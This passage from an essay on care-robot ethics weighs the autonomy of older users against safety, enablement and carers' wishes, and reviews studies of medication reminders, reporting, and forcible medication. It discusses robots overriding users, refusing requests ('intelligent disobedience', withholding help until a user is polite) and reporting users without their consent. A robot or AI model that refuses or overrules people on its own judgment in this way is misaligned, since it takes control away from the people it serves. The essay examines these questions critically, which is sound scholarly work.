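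On a relational view, people form and exercise their autonomy through relationships, so accepting help can be part of being autonomous. Joan's confidence and relationships therefore matter as well as her choices. If Claire used to come over on Sundays to cook with her and stops because the robot now cooks, Joan may have lost something even though she gets every meal she asks for. But the robot might also let her have friends round for lunch again.

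### Power that nobody is using

So far the cook and the switchable cook seem about equally good, because Joan gets the same meals from both. Some philosophers use an older idea of freedom to explain what is wrong with the switchable cook. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but only for as long as the master allows it. This idea, called freedom as non-domination, means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at their own discretion, without regard for your interests and opinions.

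Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, apply this idea to care robots. They warn that the data a robot collects at home could make older people more vulnerable to paternalistic interference from relatives and doctors, and that people may change how they behave because the robot is monitoring them. They present these examples as hypothetical, since such robots are still mostly in pilot projects.

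On most accounts nobody has treated Joan paternalistically yet, because Claire hasn't done anything. But if Joan knows about the app, she may stop asking for cake to avoid giving Claire a reason to use it. O'Shea writes in *Disability and Domination* that the effects of this kind of power can include fearful uncertainty and servility.

The term "domination" is best reserved for power without checks, because if every possible interference counted, everyone with a family would be dominated and the idea wouldn't be much use. Claire could always have hidden Joan's biscuits, but she would have had to come round, and Joan would have noticed and complained. The app works from anywhere, and Joan can't turn it off. If every change needed Joan's approval, Claire would have far less power over her, even though the robot could do all the same things. The manufacturer has power over Joan too, since it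 can change the robot's behaviour with a software update, and she would find a company harder to argue with than her daughter.

The coach interrupts her constantly, but if she can switch it off whenever she likes, it doesn't dominate her.

### The case for putting autonomy first

Sorell and Draper developed their ethical framework in ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for older people. It can fetch things, give reminders and call for help after a fall. They argue that the design of such a robot should promote six values:

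- **Autonomy** is being able to set your own goals in life and choose how to pursue them.
- **Independence**, as described above, is being able to carry them out unaided.
- **Enablement** is having, or having access to, the means of achieving them.
- **Safety** is being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- **Privacy** is being able to pursue your goals unobserved.
- **Social connectedness** is regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers you choose to meet.

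Autonomy should normally take priority when it conflicts with other values. A forgetful or clumsy forty-year-old gets to run his own life and make his own mistakes. Treating an older adult differently would be justified only if old age made people less able to lead their own lives. Losing mobility doesn't do that, and neither does ordinary forgetfulness, because we don't take decisions away from younger people with the same problems. So an older person has the same claim to autonomy as a younger one, unless she is cognitively impaired. Isolation and frailty need not weaken that claim, since the robot is there to compensate for them.

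The framework covers only people who have decision-making capacity and moderate physical disabilities. Sorell and Draper rely on this restriction when they answer the objection that they neglect carers. A critic might say that the more work and worry Joan's choices cause other people, the less say she should have over risks. They reply that the people they have in mind don't depend on carers that heavily, and that carers who want a veto should have to justify it. That seems right for Joan, but it leaves open what to do about someone who has decision-making capacity but needs help day and night.

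### Conflicts with safety

If someone tells a robot to drop him over the side of a high balcony, Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse. The request could in principle be competent and fully autonomous, but the robot normally couldn't tell whether it was. In a much less serious case, someone may prefer being bruised for a week to using a walking frame or staying in a chair. Sorell and Draper would let her get up and disable the robot's prompts about the frame.

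Sorell and Draper's reason for the balcony case, that a robot can't easily tell whether the request is competent, would justify too much on its own. A robot can't easily tell whether a request for a third whisky is competent either, and if doubt were enough, it could refuse almost anything. The cases differ in how bad and how permanent the harm would be. Sorell and Draper set a high threshold for overriding autonomy, letting it take priority even where the harm is more than minor, as long as the person can tolerate and survive it. They admit that the same fall is more serious at 90 than at 45, but warn that too cautious a standard would leave an older person with hardly any autonomy.

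An older person who wants to fry her own chips should be free to risk a burnt finger. A kitchen fire in a block of flats would also endanger her neighbours, so preventing one isn't only paternalism. A robot could still begin by telling her that the oil is smoking. Sorell and Draper prefer technology that alerts the householder first, and they suggest that competent people should generally decide for themselves what counts as an emergency.

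### Conflicts with enablement

Enablement can mean having what you need to pursue your goals, which could hardly conflict with autonomy. But when Sorell and Draper discuss conflicts, they use the word to mean getting people to do things for themselves, including things they would rather have done for them. They compare this to physiotherapy, where a therapist may coax or even coerce a patient into repeating movements, and ask whether a robot could do the same.

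Sorell and Draper tentatively suggest that whether a robot's refusal to help undermines a person's autonomy depends on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived. If Joan accepted a robot meant to keep her cooking, its refusal to peel carrots she could peel herself doesn't necessarily work against her autonomy. This is plausible in the first week, but her agreement can stop applying, since by March she may know things about the pain and boredom that she didn't know in January. Sorell and Draper add that someone who won't cooperate is resisting independence and not just expressing a taste. But they also distinguish independence from autonomy, so a person can autonomously choose to be less independent.

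Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, presented 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France with the case of Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers. She needs to move around, but she has the robot fetch her drinks instead of walking to the kitchen with it. The 122 participants were older people, informal carers and professionals. Most of the older participants wanted the user to stay in control. They also tended to think that someone who had accepted such a robot ought to cooperate with it. Some professionals worried that people who have everything done for them start to think "why should I?" and lose abilities they still have.

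Participants were judging a story, so their answers are better evidence of what they consider fair than of how they would feel after a month of being sent to the kitchen. Still, both of their views make sense if the agreement can be revised. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a 2024 review of robotic coaching for older adults, recommends that users be able to reassess the robot's role. The coach could ask Joan each evening whether she wants to peel the carrots and do it itself if she says no, though she might get less exercise.

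Sorell and Draper are also less strict about autonomy than their ranking suggests. To help isolated people keep up their social skills, engineers on the project gave the Care-O-bot a drawn face on its tablet that shows displeasure when the user is impatient. Sorell and Draper think this could be justified even if the user doesn't like it much, as long as the designers have listened to groups of older people and the robot adapts to the individual. But other people's approval is a weak reason for Joan to put up with the face.

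### A relational case against paternalistic robots

Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, also puts autonomy first but understands it relationally. She analyses ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a robot for older people who receive some public help at home but are not dependent. The robot is meant to fetch things, help with eating and drinking, call relatives, lead exercises and gather health information for carers.

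On her account, to be autonomous, people need to understand their own situation, trust their own judgement, have others to turn to and be able to rely on experts, as well as be left to make their own decisions. Trust in your own judgement depends partly on how other people treat you. If nobody thinks Joan can manage, she may start to doubt it herself. A robot that kept asking whether she was sure she had turned off the hob could also make her doubt herself, even if it never overruled her.

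Liedo also doesn't equate well-being with getting what you want. She defines it as having wider possibilities for pleasure and health. That might seem to invite paternalism, since a robot could know better than Joan what is good for her heart, but Liedo gives four reasons against it:

1. The users are competent adults, so we should presume that they can decide about their own lives.
2. Justified paternalism requires the right kind of relationship. Liedo takes this from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho. A parent may stop a child eating too many sweets, but it is much less clear that a stranger in the street may, and a robot can't have the necessary relationship with anyone.
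3. The robot doesn't replace the relatives and professionals around the user, so they can deal with conflicts between health and autonomy themselves.
4. Managing your own life is part of well-being, so paternalism damages some of what it is meant to protect.

Liedo concludes that robots like ROB-IN should not act paternalistically without human supervision. For example, if Joan keeps salting her soup against medical advice, Claire might try to get her to stop, and Liedo thinks it is at least debatable whether that would be legitimate. The robot should not do this on its own initiative. It could take part if a person had decided to intervene, but that person's decision would need its own justification.

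How much this permits depends on what counts as supervision. Suppose Claire ticks "low salt" once and the robot under-seasons the soup for a year. A person made the decision, but nobody is paying attention to how Joan feels about it. Liedo's reasons suggest a more demanding kind of supervision, in which someone who knows Joan talks to her and decides about this particular case.

Human supervision can make domination worse. Under Ho's argument, Claire may have a better claim to interfere than the robot has, but being a daughter doesn't obviously give her authority over decisions about her mother's soup. A robot that takes orders from Claire also lets her interfere in ways that previously required her to be in the kitchen.

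### How one robot can raise and lower autonomy

Li applies six of Collopy's distinctions to existing robots, in a chapter based on an article she wrote with Aimee van Wynsberghe and Sabine Roeser.

| Kinds of autonomy | What they mean | How a robot could affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional and executional | Making a choice; carrying it out | My Spoon, a feeding robot with a joystick, lets people with disabled arms choose their food and eat it without a carer |
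| Direct and delegated | Acting for yourself; authorising someone else to act | KOMPAÏ's walking frame helps people walk unaided, but its warnings could keep them indoors needlessly |
| Competent and incapacitated | Informed, sound decisions; decisions that fall short of this | The robotic seal Paro might help people think clearly by improving their mood, but could mislead them about what it is |
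| Authentic and inauthentic | Choices that fit your character; choices that don't | Paro might ease stress that makes people act unlike themselves, but its own affection isn't real |
| Immediate and long-range | Freedom now; freedom over time | Buddy, a small social robot, makes video calls easy, but relatives may then visit less |
| Negative and positive | Being left alone; being actively supported | Stevie, a monitoring robot, can inform people about their health, but monitoring they can't refuse is an intrusion |

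Most of this is reasoning about what the robots could do, not observation of people using them. The claims about Paro are the weakest. Li cites research in which people who spent time with it had better moods and less stress, but the claim that calmer people will make sounder or more authentic decisions is a guess. The distinction between immediate and long-range autonomy is more useful for Joan. The cook gives her what she wants tonight but may weaken the skills she has left, while the coach may preserve those skills but doesn't give her what she wants tonight.

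Pirhonen, Melkas and colleagues (2019), in *Could robots strengthen the sense of autonomy of older people*, look at how autonomous people feel, which can differ from how much they can actually do. Pirhonen had spent 165 hours in a Finnish assisted-living facility, where residents have their own rooms and staff on call, and interviewed ten of them. Residents kept up their sense of autonomy in three main ways:

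- **Help from family and friends** made them feel less dependent on the staff.
- **Coping strategies** included using aids, switching to easier activities, lowering their standards and comparing themselves with residents who could do less.
- **Unused possibilities** gave them something to look forward to. One woman said she had a phone to call her son with, but in eight months there she had not used it.

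Pirhonen and colleagues suggest that delivery robots could bring residents sweets and other small things, so residents would depend less on busy staff. But relatives already ran many of these errands, and their help was part of what made residents feel autonomous. If a robot took over, residents could gain convenience but lose some of that sense of autonomy. The facility had no care robots and the researchers didn't ask residents about them, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

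Feeling autonomous isn't enough, either. A resident called Helena said she could move around freely because she could wheel herself from the dining room to the door of her room, but there she had to wait for a nurse to let her in. Pareto and Coeckelbergh discuss "adaptive preferences", which people form by adjusting to limits on their choices. Joan, for example, might stop wanting cake because the robot never brings any.

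### When older people and carers want different things

Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu (2025), in *Misalignments of values and preferences*, analysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland about home monitoring technology. They found that sometimes carers wanted more safety and older people more freedom, and sometimes the reverse.

Some carers worried about people lying injured for hours with nobody to hear them, but a woman in her nineties who lived alone was more relaxed about falling: "And if I fall out… I just fall out." Other older people liked the idea of alarms and wanted to be able to call for help, while some carers doubted that monitoring made sense for people near the end of their lives. Carers also described residents who rang every five or ten minutes for very small things. So Joan might want the robot to monitor her while Claire might find this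 excessive, in which case respecting Joan's autonomy would mean more monitoring.

Tian and colleagues recommend that carers and older people discuss their views on ageing and death and look for an arrangement that suits both. They also want a minimum standard of care that applies even if both think care is unnecessary. For example, if a carer and an older person agree that emergency alerts are pointless, the carer should at least help the person think through what that preference means. Such a conversation is hard to object to, but a duty to provide minimum care could also justify pressing help on someone who has thought it through and still refuses.

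The interviewers spoke to the two groups separately, so the study can't show how often a particular carer and client disagree. It also dealt more with sensors and alarms than with robots, but one carer's story is relevant to any robot that watches people at night. Her nursing home used pressure mats that sounded an alarm when residents got out of bed. Residents who didn't want the mats got out over the foot of the bed instead.

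### Dementia and capacity that comes and goes

Nursing homes use such mats partly to stop people wandering at night, so some of those residents may well have had dementia. Neither Sorell and Draper nor Liedo offers much guidance about residents with dementia. Liedo says that someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot. That is cautious, but Pirhonen and colleagues note that most assisted-living residents now have dementing illnesses. Losing a companion robot after years of living with it could also be hard on someone just as everything else is becoming unfamiliar.

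A person's capacity to make decisions depends on the decision and the time. If Joan develops dementia, she might be able to choose her lunch but not judge whether it is safe to fry it, and she might manage in the morning what she can't manage in the evening. A robot with a single setting for "capable" would sometimes overrule her when she could decide for herself and sometimes obey her when she couldn't. People can also treat capacity as all or nothing. Informal carers in focus groups run by Bedaf and colleagues thought it less important to let cognitively impaired people make their own decisions. Applied to every decision, that view would stop Joan from choosing her lunch as well as from deciding whether to fry it.

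Joan could decide on a good day what the robot should do on a bad one, which would be a form of Collopy's delegated autonomy. But she may object when the time comes, and the robot would have to work out whether she was confused or had changed her mind. It will often get this wrong, so it should only take steps that are easy to undo. Sorell and Draper suggest something similar for floods, where the robot could cut off the water and then ask the user what to do next, turning to an outsider only if the user was incapacitated. In Joan's case, the robot could turn off the hob, tell her why and offer to make the meal itself.

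A person doesn't need to make sound decisions to be protected from domination. O'Shea applies this idea to the legal and institutional power that people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities live under. Even if Claire has to make some decisions for her mother, somebody else can check them, for instance by asking Claire for a reason for each restriction and a date for reviewing it.

Joan may no longer be able to say what she thinks of the arrangement. Pirhonen and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn about autonomy in dementia by watching how people behave with robots, because people with Alzheimer's disease can still express intentions through their bodies. If Joan pushes her plate away every time the robot brings it, she is showing something of what she thinks, but someone has to be there to notice.

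## Whether a robot may override, refuse or report

Much of the argument about robots overruling people comes back to one small scene, in which an older person won't take a medicine. Vanderelst and Willems built a survey on it, which they introduced in Robohub's *Survey* (2016). Annie lives at home with an advanced robot whose main job is to keep her safe and well. One day she refuses a medicine that it has reminded her to take. The robot could respond in at least six ways, listed here from the least to the most intrusive:

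1. **Accept** the refusal and say no more.
2. **Ask why** she doesn't want it.
3. **Remind her later**, in case she changes her mind.
4. **Persuade** her, for example by explaining what could happen without it.
5. **Tell someone**, such as a nurse or a son.
6. **Compel** her to take it.

The order is only rough, since an hour of persuasion might bother Annie more than a short message to a nurse she likes. Some responses are also hard to place. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), which simulates a care robot in assisted living, the robot can report a missed dose to a care worker, offer a follow-up reminder, or log the dose as missed and reset its timer. Logging works as a delayed report if a nurse reads the log every Friday, but amounts to accepting the refusal if nobody reads it.

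Asking why takes little effort, and the answer can change what the robot should do next. Telling Annie that she missed the dose helps if she thinks she took it, but not if the tablet makes her dizzy or she is tired of taking tablets. Yet the best-known robot for handling refusals doesn't ask, and neither do the nurses and robots in the main experiments on the subject.

ElliQ already tracks its user's medicines, as Berlinger and colleagues describe, and can alert a caregiver, but it can't force the user to take them. For now, the practical dispute is about robots persuading users and reporting to caregivers.

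### EthEl and its scores

In the late 2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a robot to decide how often to remind a patient about a medicine and when to notify someone. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they call it the first robot, to their knowledge, to base its actions on an ethical principle. They named a fuller version they had in mind EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", but other researchers also use that name for the medicine-reminder robot.

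The robot has three duties: to prevent harm from a missed dose, to secure the medicine's benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each can give way to another. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through one of the Andersons' cases, in which a doctor has prescribed something that will make a patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want it when the reminder comes. The question is whether the system should notify the overseer, typically a doctor.

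| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Missing this dose does no harm, so the first column is zero. Notifying brings a small benefit but a larger loss of autonomy. The Andersons took "don't notify" to be the right answer, following the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The system uses a learning program to look for a rule that fits all the cases for which ethicists have already supplied the right answer. It doesn't add up the rows, although doing so would give the same answer here (−1 against +1).

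The rule it found was that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons put this rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk over to the patient with the medicine, talk, and email the overseer. The overseer first enters five things: when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit the dose could bring, and how long it would take to lose that benefit.

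As an invented example of the timing, suppose a heart tablet is due at 10 a.m. and the harm from missing it rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 2 over eight hours. The robot counts only whole points. At 10 a.m. the harm is 0, so the robot can remind the patient but has no grounds to tell anyone else. By 2 p.m. the harm has reached 1, and the robot emails the doctor. With the comfort medicine, the harm stays at 0 and the lost benefit never exceeds 1, which isn't severe, so the robot may remind the patient but never reports the refusal.

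This pattern is sensible within its limits. The robot waits longer when less is at stake, and it can state its rule if someone asks why it sent the email.

### What the scores leave out

The overseer supplies all five inputs, and all of them concern the medicine. Someone who refuses the tablet because it makes her dizzy gets the same scores as someone who thinks she has already taken it, and the calculation does not include how much the first person values a clear head that afternoon.

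The robot's rule is also stricter than the Andersons' rule for human health workers. According to Hooker and Kim, a worker following that rule should challenge a decision only if it "isn't fully autonomous" and also threatens harm or a severe loss of benefit. The robot's rule omits the autonomy condition, perhaps because the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. But this omission turns soft paternalism into hard paternalism, because the robot will email Annie's doctor at two o'clock even if she understands exactly what skipping the heart tablet could do to her.

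The Andersons later scored more kinds of action. In their slides for Internet2 (2017), a US networking consortium for universities, a reminder scores 0 on respect for autonomy, a warning −1 and a notification −2. The ranking is plausible, but the table has only one row for notifying, so telling the doctor who wrote the prescription scores the same as telling a son Annie has fallen out with. The table also deducts nothing for a reminder, although the Andersons accept in Scientific American that too many reminders violate a patient's autonomy.

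Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions are a good source of right answers, because irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions and professionals seem no more reliable than anyone else. They admit that their evidence on professionals is only indirectly relevant, since it is about whether ethicists live by their beliefs. The Andersons restrict their robot to cases where most ethicists agree, and say machines shouldn't decide the others by themselves. Hooker and Kim object that not choosing is also a choice. This is right about medicines at least, since a robot that stays silent when someone refuses a dose has in effect accepted the refusal.

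Their other objection is that a number can't express what autonomy is, because the value of someone's autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would gain from ignoring it. If violating one person's autonomy benefits ten thousand others by a point each, the violation would have to score −10,001 to be ruled out, but with one beneficiary −2 would be enough. The objection assumes that the robot adds up benefits across people, which EthEl never had to do because it had only one patient. The objection could matter in a care home, where one resident's refusal of a sleeping pill might keep many others awake.

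One proposal is to judge whether a robot has overridden someone by looking at that person's reasons. The example resembles Mill's unsafe bridge. If you mean to cross the road as soon as no cars are coming, and I pull you back from a car you haven't noticed, I haven't interfered with your plan, because you never planned to walk in front of a car. The same reasoning covers informed consent. If Annie has agreed that the robot should call the nurse after she misses two heart tablets, the call doesn't override her.

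Hooker and Kim's account handles the easy cases better than EthEl's scores do, but its treatment of unexplained behaviour is worrying. They hold that interfering with behaviour doesn't violate autonomy if the behaviour has no coherent rationale, and their examples include a person who hasn't formulated a clear one. Many competent adults would struggle to explain a refusal to a robot, and their refusal should still count if all they can say is that they don't feel like it.

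### Nurses with orders to use force

The most thorough experiments on refused medicine are about forcible medication, the most extreme response. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023) by interviewing 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine residential homes in southern Finland. An interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates an unwilling patient, then asked what they thought of it.

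Most residents reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many became so absorbed in this loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily activities felt more threatened, while a few who needed the most care supposed they would get used to anything. That resignation is hard to read as consent, so a low level of complaint in care homes may not mean that residents consent.

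The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said you could at least ask a human for reasons. "A human nurse could at least themselves clarify from the doctor," said a woman of 73. About two thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and the residents were adamant that the robot was not responsible.

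The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. Everyone read a short story set in 2035, in which a doctor has ordered a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine because the patient might be in danger without it. The nurse has reason to think the medicine isn't strictly necessary, and the patient refuses it. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot and either forces the medicine on the patient or disobeys the doctor. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, each from 1 to 7.

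In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, people rated a robot that used force about one point lower than a human who did the same. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated the two about equally. The later experiments tested three possible explanations for the gap:

- **Competence.** People might assume that robots are bad at nursing. The researchers described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. The gap was 0.58 points for competent nurses and 0.68 for incompetent ones.
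- **Outcome.** People might expect a robot's decision to end badly. In some versions the patient died the next day of a sudden illness, which lowered ratings of every nurse. The robot that used force still did worse than the human, by 0.56 points when the patient lived and 0.70 when the patient died.
- **Chain of command.** The order came from a human doctor in some versions and from an AI doctor in others. The gap appeared with both. People were more approving of nurses who disobeyed when the order came from an AI.

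The gap is fairly robust, at least among people reading a story, but it's less clear what it means for Annie. Respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people liked autonomy or liked robots that question orders. The story also hints that the medicine isn't necessary, which makes force hard to defend. The nurses only compel or give way, which leaves out everything a companion robot would realistically do in between. The average ages in the four experiments ranged from 29 to 42, so only the 30 interviews come from people likely to live with such a robot soon.

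An earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems did vary the robot's response, from repeating a request to medicating by force. Laakasuo and colleagues report that its respondents generally disapproved of a care robot violating a patient's autonomy, but that their ratings depended on the robot's response and how serious the patient's condition was. This fits EthEl's general approach of tying the response to the stakes, but it doesn't establish how serious a condition must be to justify a given response.

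Responsibility may partly explain the gap. According to the University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, when the patient died, people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot, even though the nurse's decision had nothing to do with the death. Together with the interviews, this suggests an objection to robots using force, however well they nurse. The patient has nobody in the room to argue with if the robot can't answer for what it did and the doctor and programmer are elsewhere.

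### Life support, and whether the patient asked

Laakasuo's group later turned from medicines to end-of-life decisions. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments, mostly about unconscious patients, with 5,837 people. People approved less of an AI doctor withdrawing life support than of a human doctor doing so. It made no difference whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it.

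The gap closed when the doctor kept life support going and in cases of active euthanasia at the patient's own demand, for example by a lethal injection or by removing a respirator. The euthanasia result is surprising, because people usually find killing worse than letting die and might be expected to especially oppose letting a machine do it. The researchers take it as a sign of how much the patient's autonomy matters. The patient's request may not be the whole explanation, since the comparison changed the act as well as the patient's part in it. But that explanation fits the nurse experiments, where the gap also closed once the robot did what the patient wanted.

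The two projects' findings on competence differ. In the nurse experiments, describing the robot as good at its job didn't remove the gap. In the later experiments, a belief that the AI was less competent explained part of the gap, as did the difficulty of understanding its reasons. Both findings could be true if a sentence of praise in a story isn't enough to persuade readers that a robot judges as well as a person. The finding about reasons is more useful for companion robots, since the Finnish residents had wanted somebody who could explain the order. A robot that says "your doctor asked me to mention this because of your blood pressure" at least gives Annie a reason she can dispute and tells her that she can raise it with her doctor.

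### Insisting without force

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023), a Portuguese-language study, comes closer to daily life with a companion robot. It adapted the nurse story for 524 people, most of them Brazilian and the rest mainly Portuguese. A nurse or nursing robot called Lena looks after a woman at home who has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Without using force, she then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

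Participants rated Lena from 1 to 7:

| | Respects the refusal | Doesn't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People thought respecting the refusal was better and much warmer than insisting, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. Insisting made Lena seem more trustworthy only when she stressed the benefits of the medicine rather than the harm of going without it.

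The last two differences are small, but they matter to anyone who uses ratings to design a robot. A company that wants its robot to seem trustworthy has a slight reason to make it insist, while one that wants it to seem warm has a much bigger reason to make it let the matter drop. Neither rating measures whether the robot was right. People might also mean different things by "trustworthy". For example, a son may trust a robot that insists when his mother refuses, while she may trust one that accepts her refusal.

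Unlike Laakasuo and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found no difference in moral acceptance between the human and the robot. One possible reason is that both the human and the robot Lena followed instructions programmed through an AI system, so even the human was partly carrying out a computer's orders. But Laakasuo and colleagues still found a gap when the doctor was an AI, which makes this explanation less likely. It seems more plausible that people mind a robot's insistence less when it only talks. If so, people may object to robots in particular mostly when they use force, and a pushy companion robot is objectionable for much the same reasons as a pushy nurse.

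These participants weren't mainly older people either. Their average age was 39, and only 11.5% said they had ever needed healthcare assistance themselves.

### Telling the nurse, telling the family

Older people did discuss the middle of the list in the focus groups for ACCOMPANY, the European project behind the story of Marie and her leg ulcers. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) analysed all 21 groups, which by their count included 123 people, with the older participants aged 62 to 95. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues analysed only the older people's groups, which had 55 participants. Most participants came from the project's own user panels, so they may have been more open to robots than other people.

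All the older groups tended to think it was good for a robot to remind people about medicines. But one French participant said that older people keep their freedom, and "if they say no it should be no".

Marie also misleads her nurse about how much she moves around. Several older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse the truth, and one saw no point in having the robot otherwise. Others called such monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish". On the whole, the older groups were more willing than the carers to have a robot monitor people and report to professionals, which surprised Jenkins and Draper, since it was the older people's privacy at stake. Some professional carers worried that the robot might be watching them too.

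A professional carer in the British group suggested that Marie and the nurse look at the robot's printout together, which she thought would be less invasive than the robot announcing, "Actually she didn't do that when I told her three times". The nurse learns the same facts either way, but reading the printout together lets Marie be present and give her side.

Cases involving families were harder. Louis, 75, falls regularly and usually gets himself up, and he won't let the robot alert his relatives. After one fall he lay on the floor for some time and got a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. They now want to reprogram the robot to report his falls and stop him playing poker online.

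Older participants sympathised with Louis's wish to try to stand up by himself, but they were uncomfortable with letting him tell the robot never to call for help, even when he couldn't get up. Many wanted some kind of safeguard, but they didn't agree on when the robot should act. As with María, the robot could check with Louis first, but it has to call someone eventually, because he may have hit his head and be unable to answer.

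Some participants also thought that Louis's relatives had earned a say, because they were bringing him food, doing his laundry and would have to deal with the consequences of his next fall. Jenkins and Draper agree that carers' interests can sometimes outweigh an older person's, for instance when gambling debts might fall on the family. Overriding Louis for this reason isn't really paternalism, since the aim is the family's good and not his. The family's interests are a fair reason to ask him for an arrangement about falls, but a much weaker reason to reprogram his robot without him, especially as the relatives could also tell him that they will do less if he won't cooperate.

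Even people who wanted the family involved disagreed about which relatives. Many said Louis's sons should handle it and not their wives, although the wives did at least as much of the caring. When the daughters-in-law took away Louis's walking sticks to make him use a frame, most participants thought they should have consulted a professional first. A robot that sends its alerts to "family" would alert the wrong relatives in many households.

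Jenkins and Draper recommend agreeing on the terms before the robot arrives. They suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them and revisit those decisions from time to time. Annie could agree that the robot tells her nurse if she misses a heart tablet two days running but never mentions the vitamins to anyone. This is better than EthEl's email because Annie has helped to set the threshold. It would also help with companionship, since Jenkins and Draper point out that people may get less out of a robot's company if they don't trust it to keep things private. They would still put safety first, but someone who stops telling her robot how she feels, for fear that it will pass this on, is also harder to keep safe.

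If Annie agrees to the terms and then stops cooperating, Draper and colleagues think that nobody should force her, but that whoever provided the robot could reasonably take it away. They don't regard this as coercion if the goals were reasonable and she understood them from the start. That seems right for a borrowed exercise machine, but it's less convincing for a companion she has talked to every day for two years, because losing it might hurt so much that she would put up with almost anything to keep it. Draper and colleagues partly see this problem, and suggest splitting the functions between simpler devices so that people have more choice. Annie could then send back the medicine dispenser and keep the robot she likes talking to.

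They also criticise their own project for having the robot respond to reluctance with "let's do it together". This might suit a child who won't brush her teeth, but with an adult it means treating a plain refusal as a hidden request for company.

### When the robot is the one who says no

A robot can also override someone by refusing a request. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), an entry in a robotics competition, argues that a care-home robot should work out the consequences of a request and sometimes "intelligently disobey". It adds that an outright refusal to bring a resident cigarettes could make him lose face, even if the home forbids smoking. The robot's makers would therefore have to consider how it should refuse as well as whether it should.

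In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They think the robot should refuse and contact his doctor if she has told it to report heavy drinking because it could be a sign of depression or interact with his medicines. A dangerous interaction is a good reason to warn him, but the Andersons treat the doctor's instruction as sufficient and don't ask whether the patient agreed to it. At a restaurant, his doctor could advise him against the wine, but she couldn't stop the waiter from bringing it.

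In most of the ACCOMPANY groups, some participants objected to a robot refusing help as a way to improve people's behaviour. In the scenario they discussed, Nina, who is 70 and has recovered from a stroke, is rude to her daughter and carers, so the robot stops helping her until she is polite. A British participant compared this to asking a three-year-old for the magic word and called it infantilising. The Dutch groups valued politeness more, even towards a machine, and were more willing to accept the idea. Participants also worried that Nina could come to harm if the robot refused her needed help.

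In Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked the public whether a robot should obey a patient's unhealthy request, and whether it matters who owns the robot. In its scenarios, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, orders a drink against her doctor's advice, and Jack, a 42-year-old who is severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke, asks for junk food. The poll drew 325 responses. More than three quarters said that the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Yet people split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

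The respondents were self-selected and weren't a sample of older people, so the percentages are weak evidence. The inconsistency is more informative. Respondents may have taken ownership as a sign of other things, such as what the robot is for and who agreed to it. A robot that a hospital sends home with a patient is there to support recovery, and people may assume that the patient has accepted it. One respondent suggested that the robot should object once or twice and then obey. That would suit Emma better than a flat refusal if she is competent, though addiction makes it harder to tell how freely she is choosing.

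Ownership alone would be a poor basis for deciding whose wishes a robot should follow. Public agencies in several US states give ElliQ to older people for free, while other users pay a monthly fee. If robots followed their owners' wishes, two neighbours with the same illness and the same robot could have different rights to decide how they spend their evenings, and the poorer one would usually have fewer.

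## How a human-like body changes the role people give the robot

A loudspeaker and a few sensors are enough to remind someone to take her tablets, question a fourth glass of wine or report a fall, so a companion robot does not need a body for these tasks, let alone a human-like one. Sorell and Draper offer a good reason to give it a body anyway, which is that a robot can help a lonely person just by being in the room.

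### The sense that someone is there

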